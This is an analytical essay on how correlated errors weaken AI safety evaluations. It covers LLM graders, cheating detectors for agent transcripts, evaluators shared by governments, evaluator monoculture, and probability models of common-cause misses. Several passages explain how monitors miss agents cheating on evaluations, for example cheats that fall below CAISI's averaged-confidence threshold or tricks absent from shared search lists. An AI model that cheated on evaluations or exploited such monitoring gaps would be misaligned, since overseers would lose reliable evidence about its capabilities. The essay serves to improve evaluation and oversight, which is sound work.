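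The larger grader disagreed with the human marker on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. UK AISI reports averages of about 23% and 28%. In most languages, both graders were more lenient than the human markers, so relying on either would have made the model look safer. In Mandarin Chinese, both were stricter.

Some disagreements had a clear cause. One task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the graders classed it as harmless. In other runs, an agent started on a harmful request, then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some graders passed it because the harm was incomplete.

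Human markers make mistakes too. They sometimes disagreed about the same run, and some were quicker than others to say that a run couldn't be judged. The exercise also used only one run for each task, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The errors mostly went in the same direction, which is more informative.

The averages don't show how much protection the second grader gave. If the two graders' disagreements with people were independent, both would be wrong on about 6% of tasks (0.23 × 0.28). But the same averages would also be possible if they were never wrong together, or if they were wrong together on 23% of tasks. Whenever both graders were wrong about a run, they agreed with each other, because each could only choose safe or unsafe.

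### Why a second grader may add little

Suppose two graders each miss 20% of unsafe runs, and the evaluator investigates any run that either one flags. If the misses were independent, the pair would miss 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. The evaluator has people label a sample of runs and finds that 12% of the unsafe ones got past both graders. Adding the second grader has therefore cut the miss rate by 8 percentage points, half the 16 that the evaluator expected.

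The correlation between the two graders' misses is

(0.12 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5.

A correlation of 0 would leave 4% missed by both, and a correlation of 1 would leave all 20%.

There is good evidence that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 open models tested on questions that mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

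Choosing a grader from another company reduces shared errors only modestly. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the first set, and 7 points more often in the second. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. An evaluator who picks the two best available graders may therefore choose two with similar weaknesses.

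Some of the agreement in these figures may come from errors in benchmark answer keys. If the key is wrong on a question, every model that gives the right answer will appear to have made the same mistake, and accurate models will do this most often. Evaluators can look for these errors by rechecking the key wherever several strong models agree on an answer marked wrong.

The models that Kim and colleagues studied are now old, but newer work points the same way. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), researchers had nine grader models label the same items and measured how far their errors went together. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent graders that would give as much information. For n graders whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

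n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With nine graders this comes to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, we would expect less than one such item.

Adding more graders would hardly help. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, about 2.6 here, and a hundred graders with the same correlation would be worth 2.5 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this kind of ceiling for graders that are equally accurate and equally correlated. Real graders vary in both respects, so the formula is a rough guide. It also describes how informative a panel's combined verdict is, not the share of unsafe runs that every grader misses. For a safety test, the evaluator should measure that share directly.

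An average can also hide a particular weakness. The graders in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* labelled items as contradictions too often, and this accounted for half of the confusions on the items that all nine got wrong. In the joint exercise, both graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A second grader might add a lot in English and almost nothing in Telugu, so the human-marked sample needs enough runs from each language or type of task.

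The sample that people check has to include runs that both graders called safe, because all shared misses are among them. Checking only the runs on which the graders disagree would improve the grading of those runs but leave every shared miss uncorrected.

The sample also has to be large. If people find 100 unsafe runs and both graders miss the same 12, the 95% range for the shared miss rate is about 7% to 20%. This range excludes the 4% expected if the graders' errors were independent, but at its upper end the second grader would catch nothing the first missed. If one run in twenty is unsafe, people have to mark about 2,000 runs to find those 100. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of grader and tested model against known answers, which multiplies the work.

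### Better information for the graders

Giving graders information they lack may help more than adding another grader. In the fraud strand, graders had to work out for themselves whether a task was malicious, although the organizers already knew. France's institute wrote a version of the instructions without this step. Telling graders the answer would prevent mistakes like the one about the stolen accounts, which a third grader with the original instructions might well have made too.

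CAISI learned something similar when it built its cheating detector. The detector's three models often raised false alarms on hacking challenges, but became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Disagreements among the three also showed CAISI's staff where the instructions were unclear.

CAISI reported a cheat when the three models' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 5 or more. This threshold suits a study designed to limit false accusations. But if a model that detects nothing counts as zero, a cheat that only one model detects can average at most 3.3, so it goes unreported. Someone looking for rare and dangerous behavior would do better to follow up anything that a single model flags, despite the extra work. CAISI's staff confirmed the successful cheats by hand, which removes false alarms but can't recover cheats that the models missed.

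UK AISI goes further and has people review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes. It also tested its own cheating monitor on examples of cheating that people had found. This test gives a fair estimate of how often the monitor misses cheats that people recognize, but not of how often it misses cheats that people overlook.

Governments are starting to share these detectors too. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a method that CAISI wrote with UK AISI and other evaluators, as well as Inspect Scout, a transcript search tool that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs. Each institute will probably find more cheating with the tool than it would alone. But if both search for the same list of tricks, both will miss any trick that isn't on the list. To test for this, each could plant cheats of its own design in a batch of transcripts for the other to search.

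## When several governments rely on the same evaluators

Government institutes pay outside organizations to do much of the work of writing tasks, answer keys, marking rules and the lists of tricks that cheating detectors search for. Some of these organizations supply more than one government, and some also test models for developers, so two official assessments can share an author with no mention of it in either. These connections appear mostly in procurement notices and suppliers' announcements.

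### SecureBio's two government clients

SecureBio, the biosecurity group that tested GPT-6 Astra, works for both the American and the European authorities. In August 2025 NIST picked five suppliers to write chemical and biological tests for AI models. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) lists them as Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Signature Science (2025) announced that the tests are for CAISI.

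An agreement of this type fixes the terms of future orders but doesn't promise any. This one has a ceiling of $3 million and can run for five years. Federal Compass' contracts database entry, *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, lists one order to SecureBio for about $332,000, effective October 2025.

In February 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, chose a consortium to study how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the consortium. SecureBio (2026) describes the work as its second major government contract, after the CAISI award. Over three years, SecureBio will fit its Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework, write new tests, compare models with human experts and build software to run the evaluations.

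OpenAI and SecureBio both ran that virology test on Astra. If the AI Office runs it on a future model, assessments by the developer, a third-party evaluator and a government could all be based on one set of questions. It is unclear whether CAISI also uses the test, since the NIST notice is for developing evaluations and doesn't name any.

The AI Office will also have material of its own. In its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, the European Commission asks suppliers for new tools that are private to the Commission and for help adding existing public tests. New private questions would guard against models that have memorized the old ones. But if SecureBio writes them, they will still reflect SecureBio's view of which laboratory skills matter.

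### The rest of the European tender

FAR.AI's consortium won one of the tender's six contracts. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the tender's total value at €9.08 million, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* gives the value of each lot.

| Lot | Subject | Value | Winner, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
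| 2 | Cyber offense | €2 million | Not known |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not known |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Leader not known; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark |
| 6 | Software for testing models as agents | €1.08 million | Not known |

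The four lots without a known winner or leader are worth €6.08 million, about two-thirds of the total. Lot 6 matters most for shared errors because it covers software and methods for running tests across several kinds of risk. A fault there could affect the results of tests that five otherwise separate teams had designed.

Lot 5 shows that the Commission doesn't buy everything from the same group of organisations. Technopolis Group is working on it with partner firms and academics from Leiden and Oxford, and none of its named partners belongs to FAR.AI's consortium. Technopolis has worked with the AI Office before, though, helping to prepare the first code of practice for general-purpose AI.

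### Who supplies Britain

SaferAI, a small Paris organization and a partner in Lot 1, has also worked for the British government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review UK AISI's methods for assessing risk, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025). Four months later, FAR.AI announced that SaferAI was part of the consortium that will supply the AI Office with risk models, scenarios and thresholds. SaferAI has therefore reviewed how Britain judges these risks and is helping to decide how the EU will judge them. This link is weaker than the one created by the virology test, because the British contract was small and a reviewer has less influence than an author.

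Irregular, which tested Astra's hacking ability, has a stronger link. It was called Pattern Labs until 2025 and designed evaluations for the British government under that name. Contracts Finder (2024), a government register, records a £293,151 contract for three months of cyber evaluation and advice at the start of 2024. A second contract on the register, worth £459,000, ran from September 2024 to June 2025. It asked Pattern Labs to design questions for the most important capabilities and to explain why the suite as a whole was comprehensive, which meant the company had to justify its own choice of tests.

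Someone comparing a UK AISI report on a model's cyber ability with one from Irregular needs to know how much of that early design survives, and it may be very little. UK AISI has since hired others, including Rethink Priorities UK, which won a contract worth up to £5 million for research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities (DSIT, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025).

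Evaluators can also share a name without being the same organization. Deloitte LLP in London built a set of chemical and biological benchmarks for UK AISI for £400,000, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), and Deloitte Consulting LLP in Virginia is on NIST's list for the same subject. The two are separate partnerships in one international network. They may share specialists or methods, but the notices don't show that they do.

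Neither METR nor Apollo Research appears as a supplier in any of these notices, but they could still work with governments. Much cooperation involves no purchase, so a list of contracts gives only a minimum estimate of what the institutes share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, for example, announced a formal research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a US nonprofit that makes software for computing on data across organizations without exposing it. Governments also share material with one another. In the 2025 joint exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran CAISI's version of Cybench as fellow members of a network.

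### The outside evaluations that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026, traced all 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 public system cards to their evaluators and those evaluators' funders. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. Others had done the remaining 166 or so, a little over two per card. The same outside organizations appear in different developers' cards, and in some cases the developers help to fund them.

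The mapping also showed that funding comes from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and is significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. Random allocation is a weak benchmark, since no funder gives at random and a charity that cares about biosecurity will support the few groups that work on it. Still, if one funder stops funding work on a type of risk, several evaluators may stop testing for it in the same year.

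The figures cover only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. They also start from system cards, so they leave out assessments that developers don't cite, such as CAISI's reports on Chinese models. Outside evaluation is probably somewhat broader than the mapping suggests, but not by much for tests before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialized private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Three of those four tested Astra.

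### What a supplier can bring from one client to the next

Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, a copy of a British tender, gives an idea of how much of a test a supplier may provide. UK AISI wanted a supplier to write questions and marking lists, find experts for the human baseline, and have experts grade answers. UK AISI gives detailed guidance on each item, which limits the supplier's discretion. But it also buys some of the thinking behind its tests. In late 2024 it sought a partner to enrich its models of how attackers might defeat a system's safeguards, in a contract listed on Contracts Finder at £298,000 to £600,000.

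Test questions are the easiest thing to reuse. Readers can spot a reused public test by its name, but reuse is harder to spot when the test is private. If SecureBio wrote one private set of questions for CAISI and another for the AI Office, outsiders couldn't tell whether the second was new or a light revision of the first.

Human baselines are expensive, which makes them tempting to reuse. OpenAI's warning level for the virology test comes from 36 virologists. Suppose that individual virologists' scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The average of 36 people then has a standard error of

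12 / √36 = 2 points.

If three clients each recruited 36 virologists of their own, the average of all 108 would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. If all three instead use the original 36, the standard error stays at 2 points however many reports cite the figure, and those reports all err in the same direction. A second group of virologists would help less if the same supplier recruited it through the same contacts, because any bias in who agrees to take part would carry over.

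A baseline can become a threshold. OpenAI already uses the virologists' results as one, and FAR.AI's consortium has to propose thresholds to the AI Office. If the consortium proposes the same number, a company and its regulator will use the same threshold, and a model that scores just below it will pass both assessments.

The people doing the evaluations can also introduce shared errors. A biologist who decides that a half-useful answer about growing a virus is harmless will probably make the same decision for the next client. Broader beliefs carry over too, such as a consultant's view that every serious attack starts with a stolen password. If a supplier's staff write tests mostly about practical laboratory work, but would-be attackers fail mainly at getting hold of materials, every client's test will concentrate on the wrong obstacle.

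Writing a test and running it are in principle separate jobs, so a government could buy a test and run it itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, which compares development by governments, contractors, grant-funded groups and AI companies, notes that the two jobs sometimes overlap. SecureBio, for instance, writes tests for governments and also runs tests on developers' unreleased models. That experience probably makes its tests better, since it has seen how strong models behave on them. It also means the AI Office may receive a method that has already been through several rounds of work with the companies the office regulates.

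### Conditions that developers set for everyone

Even evaluators that share no staff, funders or questions all depend on the developer for access. In its published framework, OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators when it decides that a release calls for deeper testing, and even then only "when available and feasible." *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 25% for third-party replication of its evaluations because it made no firm commitment to have any replicated.

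In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that frontier companies largely decide what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. They cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and set very short deadlines. GovAI points out that it is also hard to judge from outside whether a developer's internal safeguards work.

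These conditions are themselves a shared cause of error. Suppose a developer gives four evaluators three days each with a model, and the model has a dangerous ability that appears only after two weeks of work on the scaffold. All four will probably report that they found nothing. A fifth evaluator from a different country and profession would report the same after three days.

A reader can sometimes anticipate this from the reports themselves. If every outside report on a model mentions a few days of access, their agreement covers only what someone can find in that time. Kalkar and colleagues want to let evaluators return a verdict of insufficient evidence, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information. Apollo's cautious verdict on Astra came close to such a verdict.

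### The monoculture argument

Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), as reported by Kalkar and colleagues, argue more generally that many current evaluators of frontier models have "much cultural or social entanglement" with employees of frontier companies. The two groups share professional and social networks and belong to similar schools of thought about the dangers of AI. This risks creating an ideological "monoculture" that weakens scrutiny of both methods and findings.

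Neither rules about money nor separate software would remove this problem, because an evaluator could still test only for the dangers that it and the developer's staff already discuss. A table of assessments might show this overlap only in the column for the author of the risk scenario.

The contracts give the argument some support. GovAI, for example, is helping the AI Office model threats and has also published a case for embedding evaluators inside companies. But this is only evidence of who works with whom. As Kalkar and colleagues present it, the argument by Bogen and her co-authors includes no case in which close ties led evaluators to miss something that an outsider then found. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the question, because their organizations include Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which could gain work if governments wanted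 a wider range of evaluators and risks.

A bill that Anthropic has proposed to Congress shows how a shared view of risk could be written into law. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Every evaluator working under such a law would look for harm on that scale, and none would have much reason to report a model that could do $200 million of damage to one hospital chain after another.

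Others think that evaluators share a deeper assumption. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that evaluation organizations let development continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. Its author would instead require companies to prove that their systems are safe. More testing can't settle this disagreement, because it is about who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Under the stricter rule, four reports that found no dangerous ability wouldn't be enough to permit a model's release, because failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model is safe.

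### Scarce experts and better tests

Governments can reply that few people can do this work. DSIT hired SaferAI without competition, citing technical reasons. According to a notice on Find a Tender, another British register, only Pattern Labs could supply certain cyber evaluation work for the institute. In the United States, NIST used a special hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates" to advertise a job building CAISI's own evaluations of biological AI models.

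Officials can have other reasons to say that only one supplier will do, such as wanting to avoid a slow tender. When DSIT held competitions, it got four bids for the chemical and biological benchmarks in 2024 and 18 for the £5 million contract in 2025. The 18 bids make it hard to believe that only a handful of organizations could ever do cyber evaluations, although a bid doesn't prove competence and the larger contract was more attractive. Biology may be different, since good tests need people with years of laboratory experience who can be trusted with dangerous knowledge.

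Another reply is that a good specialist may be worth more than several independent amateurs. Suppose that one specialist misses 5% of dangerous models. If three governments all rely on it, 5% of dangerous models get past all three. Now suppose that each government hires a different generalist instead, that each generalist misses 30%, and that their misses are independent. Then

0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 2.7%

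of dangerous models get past all three, so the generalists do better together. With a miss rate of 40% each, the figure is 6.4% and the specialist wins. The break-even point is about 37%.

The generalists' advantage depends on two conditions that may not hold. Their misses have to be independent, which is unlikely if they all have the same three days of access or learned the subject from the specialist's papers. Somebody also has to act when only one of the three raises an alarm. Weak evaluators tend to raise more false alarms, and after a few, a government may start waiting for a second opinion before acting.

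Governments also add their own tests, so the overlap is never complete. CAISI's private PortBench and UK AISI's supply-chain test of Astra are the best available examples of government institutes finding something that a rerun would have missed. But outsiders may write the tests a government owns. In October 2025, UK AISI said on Contracts Finder that it needed outside evaluations "to massively increase the number" in its suite.

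The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, similarly justifies outside assessment by saying that it can bring in expertise and perspectives that complement internal work. Hiring the same leading specialist several times makes sense as a way to get expertise, but the second hiring adds much less perspective than the first.

### Evidence that would help to decide

The dispute is about whether outsiders catch problems that the field's specialists miss, and an experiment could measure this. The organizers would prepare a batch of models and tests with 40 known problems, such as a hidden ability, a broken environment or a grader that passes harmful answers. The usual specialists and a group of capable outsiders would then examine the batch separately.

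Suppose the specialists find 32 of the 40 problems and the outsiders find 20. The specialists clearly do better overall, but whether the outsiders add anything depends on the eight problems the specialists missed. If the two groups' misses are independent, the outsiders should find about half of those eight, or four. If they find none, some problems are probably hard for everyone, and hiring the outsiders would add cost and little else. (If the misses were independent, the outsiders would find none of the eight less than 1% of the time.) If they find six, the specialists have a blind spot that people from elsewhere don't share, as Bogen and her co-authors would predict.

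The organizers would need to avoid building their own blind spots into the batch. If former METR or OpenAI staff chose all 40 problems, the batch could only contain problems they think of. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing independent proficiency tests from forensic science, where laboratories use them to show how well their staff do the work. Such tests would measure each evaluator's accuracy, and comparing the answers problem by problem would show whether evaluators make the same mistakes.

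Simpler checks would also help. A government could recruit its own virologists to take SecureBio's test and see whether they score about the same as the original 36. Two institutes could privately compare the questions they bought from the same supplier and publish only the share that match. Either check might take a few weeks, and a good result would be a reason to worry less about the contracts.

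A record of how often existing evaluators agree wouldn't help much in judging their independence. Competent independent evaluators would often agree because they are right, but so would an entangled group whose members think alike.

### Accenture and the embedded evaluators

The group of evaluators may change as demand for them grows. Under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, and METR and Apollo have since begun this work. This should reduce errors caused by short visits and late access, because an evaluator who works alongside the developer for months can watch a model during training and examine the systems around it.

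Embedding could also entrench the evaluators who get in first, because they will learn how each company's systems work and newcomers can't learn that anywhere else. Daily contact with the developer's staff will deepen the closeness that Bogen and her co-authors worry about. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings have already appeared. If an embedded evaluator finds a problem but can't publish it, readers who have only the public reports won't learn about it.

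The clearest example of a new evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm that formed a partnership with Anthropic to set up a full evaluation practice. Accenture is far larger than METR or Apollo, and most of its people come from outside the small field of AI safety, so it could make different mistakes. How much its mistakes differ depends on where it gets its methods. If Accenture's consultants learn the work from Anthropic's staff and run Anthropic's tests, its reports will add little independent evidence.

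### What the new laws ask for

American lawmakers want more independent evaluation too. Kalkar and colleagues list the main measures as of October 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | What it does | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed, May 2026 | Pilot scheme for up to five evaluators, who assess AI systems against standards set by the state | Department of Consumer Protection |
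| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, July 2026 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Not specified |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, September 2026 | Official status for qualified evaluators; no developer has to hire one | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, September 2026 | AI auditors must register by 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models twice a year | CAISI |
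| FRONTIER AI Act | In Congress since July 2026 | Assessments of very large frontier developers every six months | Department of Commerce |

Of the measures enacted or in force, only the Illinois law requires frontier developers to hire an evaluator. California's SB 813 could produce a longer list of approved evaluators, but it doesn't require developers to use any of them.

The Illinois audit may not produce a second measurement of a model. In the passage that GovAI quotes, the law requires an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section," which include publishing a safety framework. An auditor could check that the company has a framework and follows it without running any tests. Accounting and consulting firms are used to that kind of work, so the law may bring in people from outside the usual group of evaluators. It would be useful for them to check whether the developer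 ran the tests it promised to run, but they might not notice if one of those tests was flawed.

Much depends on how officials decide who is qualified. The Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the frontier companies. If officials take competence to mean experience with unreleased frontier models, METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular will already qualify, but most newcomers won't, because developers decide who gets that experience. California's criteria are expertise, independence and documented methods, which a university laboratory without that experience might be able to show. The European Commission is working out similar requirements for the outside evaluators that its code of practice relies on.

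The federal draft would add another connection by having CAISI license the evaluators. According to NIST, CAISI's duties already include voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as developers, and CAISI also buys tests from some evaluators. If SecureBio applied for a license, CAISI might judge its biology work partly by comparing it with tests that SecureBio had written. A mistake common to both could make their results agree, and that agreement would look like a sign of quality.

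## Estimating how much another assessment adds

Another assessment is worth having if it would catch a danger that all the existing ones would miss. How much it adds depends on what the assessments share, as the short calculation below shows. The probabilities used are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured them for AI assessments.

### Four assessments with a shared weakness

Suppose that a model has a dangerous capability, and that each of four assessments has a 0.2 chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, the chance that all four miss it is

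0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or about one in 600.

Now suppose that all four use the same test network, and that with probability 0.05 a fault in it hides the capability from everyone. If the fault doesn't hide it, each assessment misses it separately with probability q. Each should still miss 0.2 of the time overall, to keep the comparison fair, so

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.2, which gives q = 0.158.

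The chance that all four miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁴ = 0.051.

This is about 30 times the figure for independent assessments, although no single assessment is any worse. Almost all of it comes from the common cause, since the second term is only 0.0006.

A fifth assessment on the same network changes the exponent from 4 to 5, and the total stays at about 0.050. A hundred such assessments could not bring it below 0.05. But suppose that an assessment with its own network replaces one of the four. If it also misses 0.2 of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four miss is

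0.2 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³) = 0.011.

Adding the new assessment to the original four would give 0.010, so the assessment it replaced added very little. With just two assessments that had nothing in common, the chance of both missing would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is lower than for any number of assessments that share the fault.

### When a replacement stops helping

If the newcomer misses a danger with probability m, the chance that all four miss it is about 0.054m. The replacement is therefore an improvement unless the newcomer misses more than 94% of dangers. A newcomer that misses 60% would reduce the chance that all four miss from 0.051 to 0.032.

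*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a similar argument about techniques for keeping AI systems safe. If each technique has a 0.1 probability of failing and they always fail together, the probability that all of them fail is still 0.1, however many are used. The paper concludes that researchers should often favor a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it is more likely to fail.

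This conclusion depends on how likely the common cause is. In the table, each assessment still misses 0.2 of the time overall.

| Chance of the common cause | All four miss | All five miss, if the fifth shares the cause | All four miss, after one replacement | Replacement helps if it misses less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 20% |
| 0.001 | 0.0026 | 0.0013 | 0.0018 | 29% |
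| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.011 | 94% |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 99% |

If the common cause has a probability of only 0.001, a fifth assessment of the same kind helps more than a replacement, and a replacement that misses 30% of dangers is slightly harmful.

The new assessment may also be less independent than it looks. Suppose it has its own network but the same three days of access as the others, and so misses 80% of the dangers that they all miss through their common cause. If its overall miss rate is still 0.2, replacing one of the four assessments with it lowers the chance that all four miss a danger only from 0.051 to 0.041.

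All of this assumes that somebody acts on a single alarm. If a government waits for two, the replacement doesn't help, because whenever the common cause prevents the other three assessments from raising an alarm, the new one can supply only one. The chance that the government fails to act is 0.063 with the original four and 0.066 after the replacement.

### How much four clean results should reassure

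A reader with four clean reports wants to know how likely it is that the model is dangerous anyway. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(dangerous, given clean results) = pM / (pM + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the probability the reader gave the danger before seeing the assessments, M is the chance that every assessment would miss it, and F is the chance that a harmless model would pass every assessment. The table uses p = 0.3 and, for simplicity, F = 1 (no false alarms).

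| Clean results | Remaining concern if misses are independent | Remaining concern with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 2.1% |

The first clean report lowers the chance of danger equally in both columns. After four, a reader who assumes independence puts that chance at about one in 1,500, but with the common cause it should be about one in 50 (2.1%). Replacing one of the four with the assessment that has its own network would lower the 2.1% to 0.5%. Clean results are less reassuring if assessments also raise false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, independently of the others, the 2.1% rises to 3.2%.

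Readers seldom know which column applies to them. A table of what each assessment rests on, like the one for GPT-6 Astra, can suggest where a common cause might be but not how likely it is. Even a mild suspicion matters, though. A reader who sees a 10% chance that the four reports share this weakness should use

M = 0.9 × 0.0016 + 0.1 × 0.051 = 0.0065,

which is four times the independent figure. More than three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the reader thinks unlikely.

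### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

The broken network is a shared part, which someone could find and replace. People can also make the same mistakes without sharing any parts. In the 1980s, software engineers tested how often this happens in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority of the outputs. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

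In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 programs to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

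The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. To find out how often two or more should fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson started from each program's own failure rate pᵢ. The chance that no program fails on an input, P₀, is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). Adding up the chances that each program is the only one to fail gives P₁. Out of a million inputs, the expected number with two or more failures is

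1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁).

In one experiment, 27 programs written separately to the same specification were run on one million inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail on about 127 of those inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight of the programs failed at once.

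Some of the shared faults were gaps in reasoning. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the second case. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

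### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between programmers. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. It is close to zero for an easy input and higher for a hard one. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both their programs fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, and

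average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice programs fail together more often than that. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

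The effect can be much larger than that. In one of their hypothetical cases, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and a majority vote must fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed if some inputs are harder than others. If more than half of all programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding programs makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

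The four-assessment example fits the same formula, with dangers in place of inputs and assessors in place of programmers. θ is 1 for the 5% of dangers that every assessor misses, and 0.158 for the rest. Every assessor could miss a danger for reasons other than faulty software. For example, it might appear only after two weeks of work on the scaffold, which is longer than any of them has.

### Objections to the experiment

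Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an early proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. They said that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a casual classroom exercise with too small a problem and too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study that found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance.

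In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on an average of only 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported enough data to compare. The 200 tests were an entry requirement for the experiment, and the students had done their own testing first. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and theirs was six, but much of the extra length prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

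Their reply about the 82 faults is the most useful one for comparing assessments. UCLA had counted identical faults, but a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. Two assessments can likewise miss the same capability for unrelated reasons, so comparing their bug lists would not show how often they fail together.

The replies settle the narrow question fairly well. A NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, later tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. The critics' broader claim, that better methods would reduce shared failures, remained untested, and Knight and Leveson called for controlled experiments on it. They had limited their own conclusion to one problem, acknowledged that they had used students and small programs, and never said that writing several versions was useless.

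### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. In a million inputs, two or more of those 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many computed the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

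Switching to another company's agent only slightly reduced the overlap in failures. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, which makes 210 pairs. In 65% of pairs from the same agent system, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

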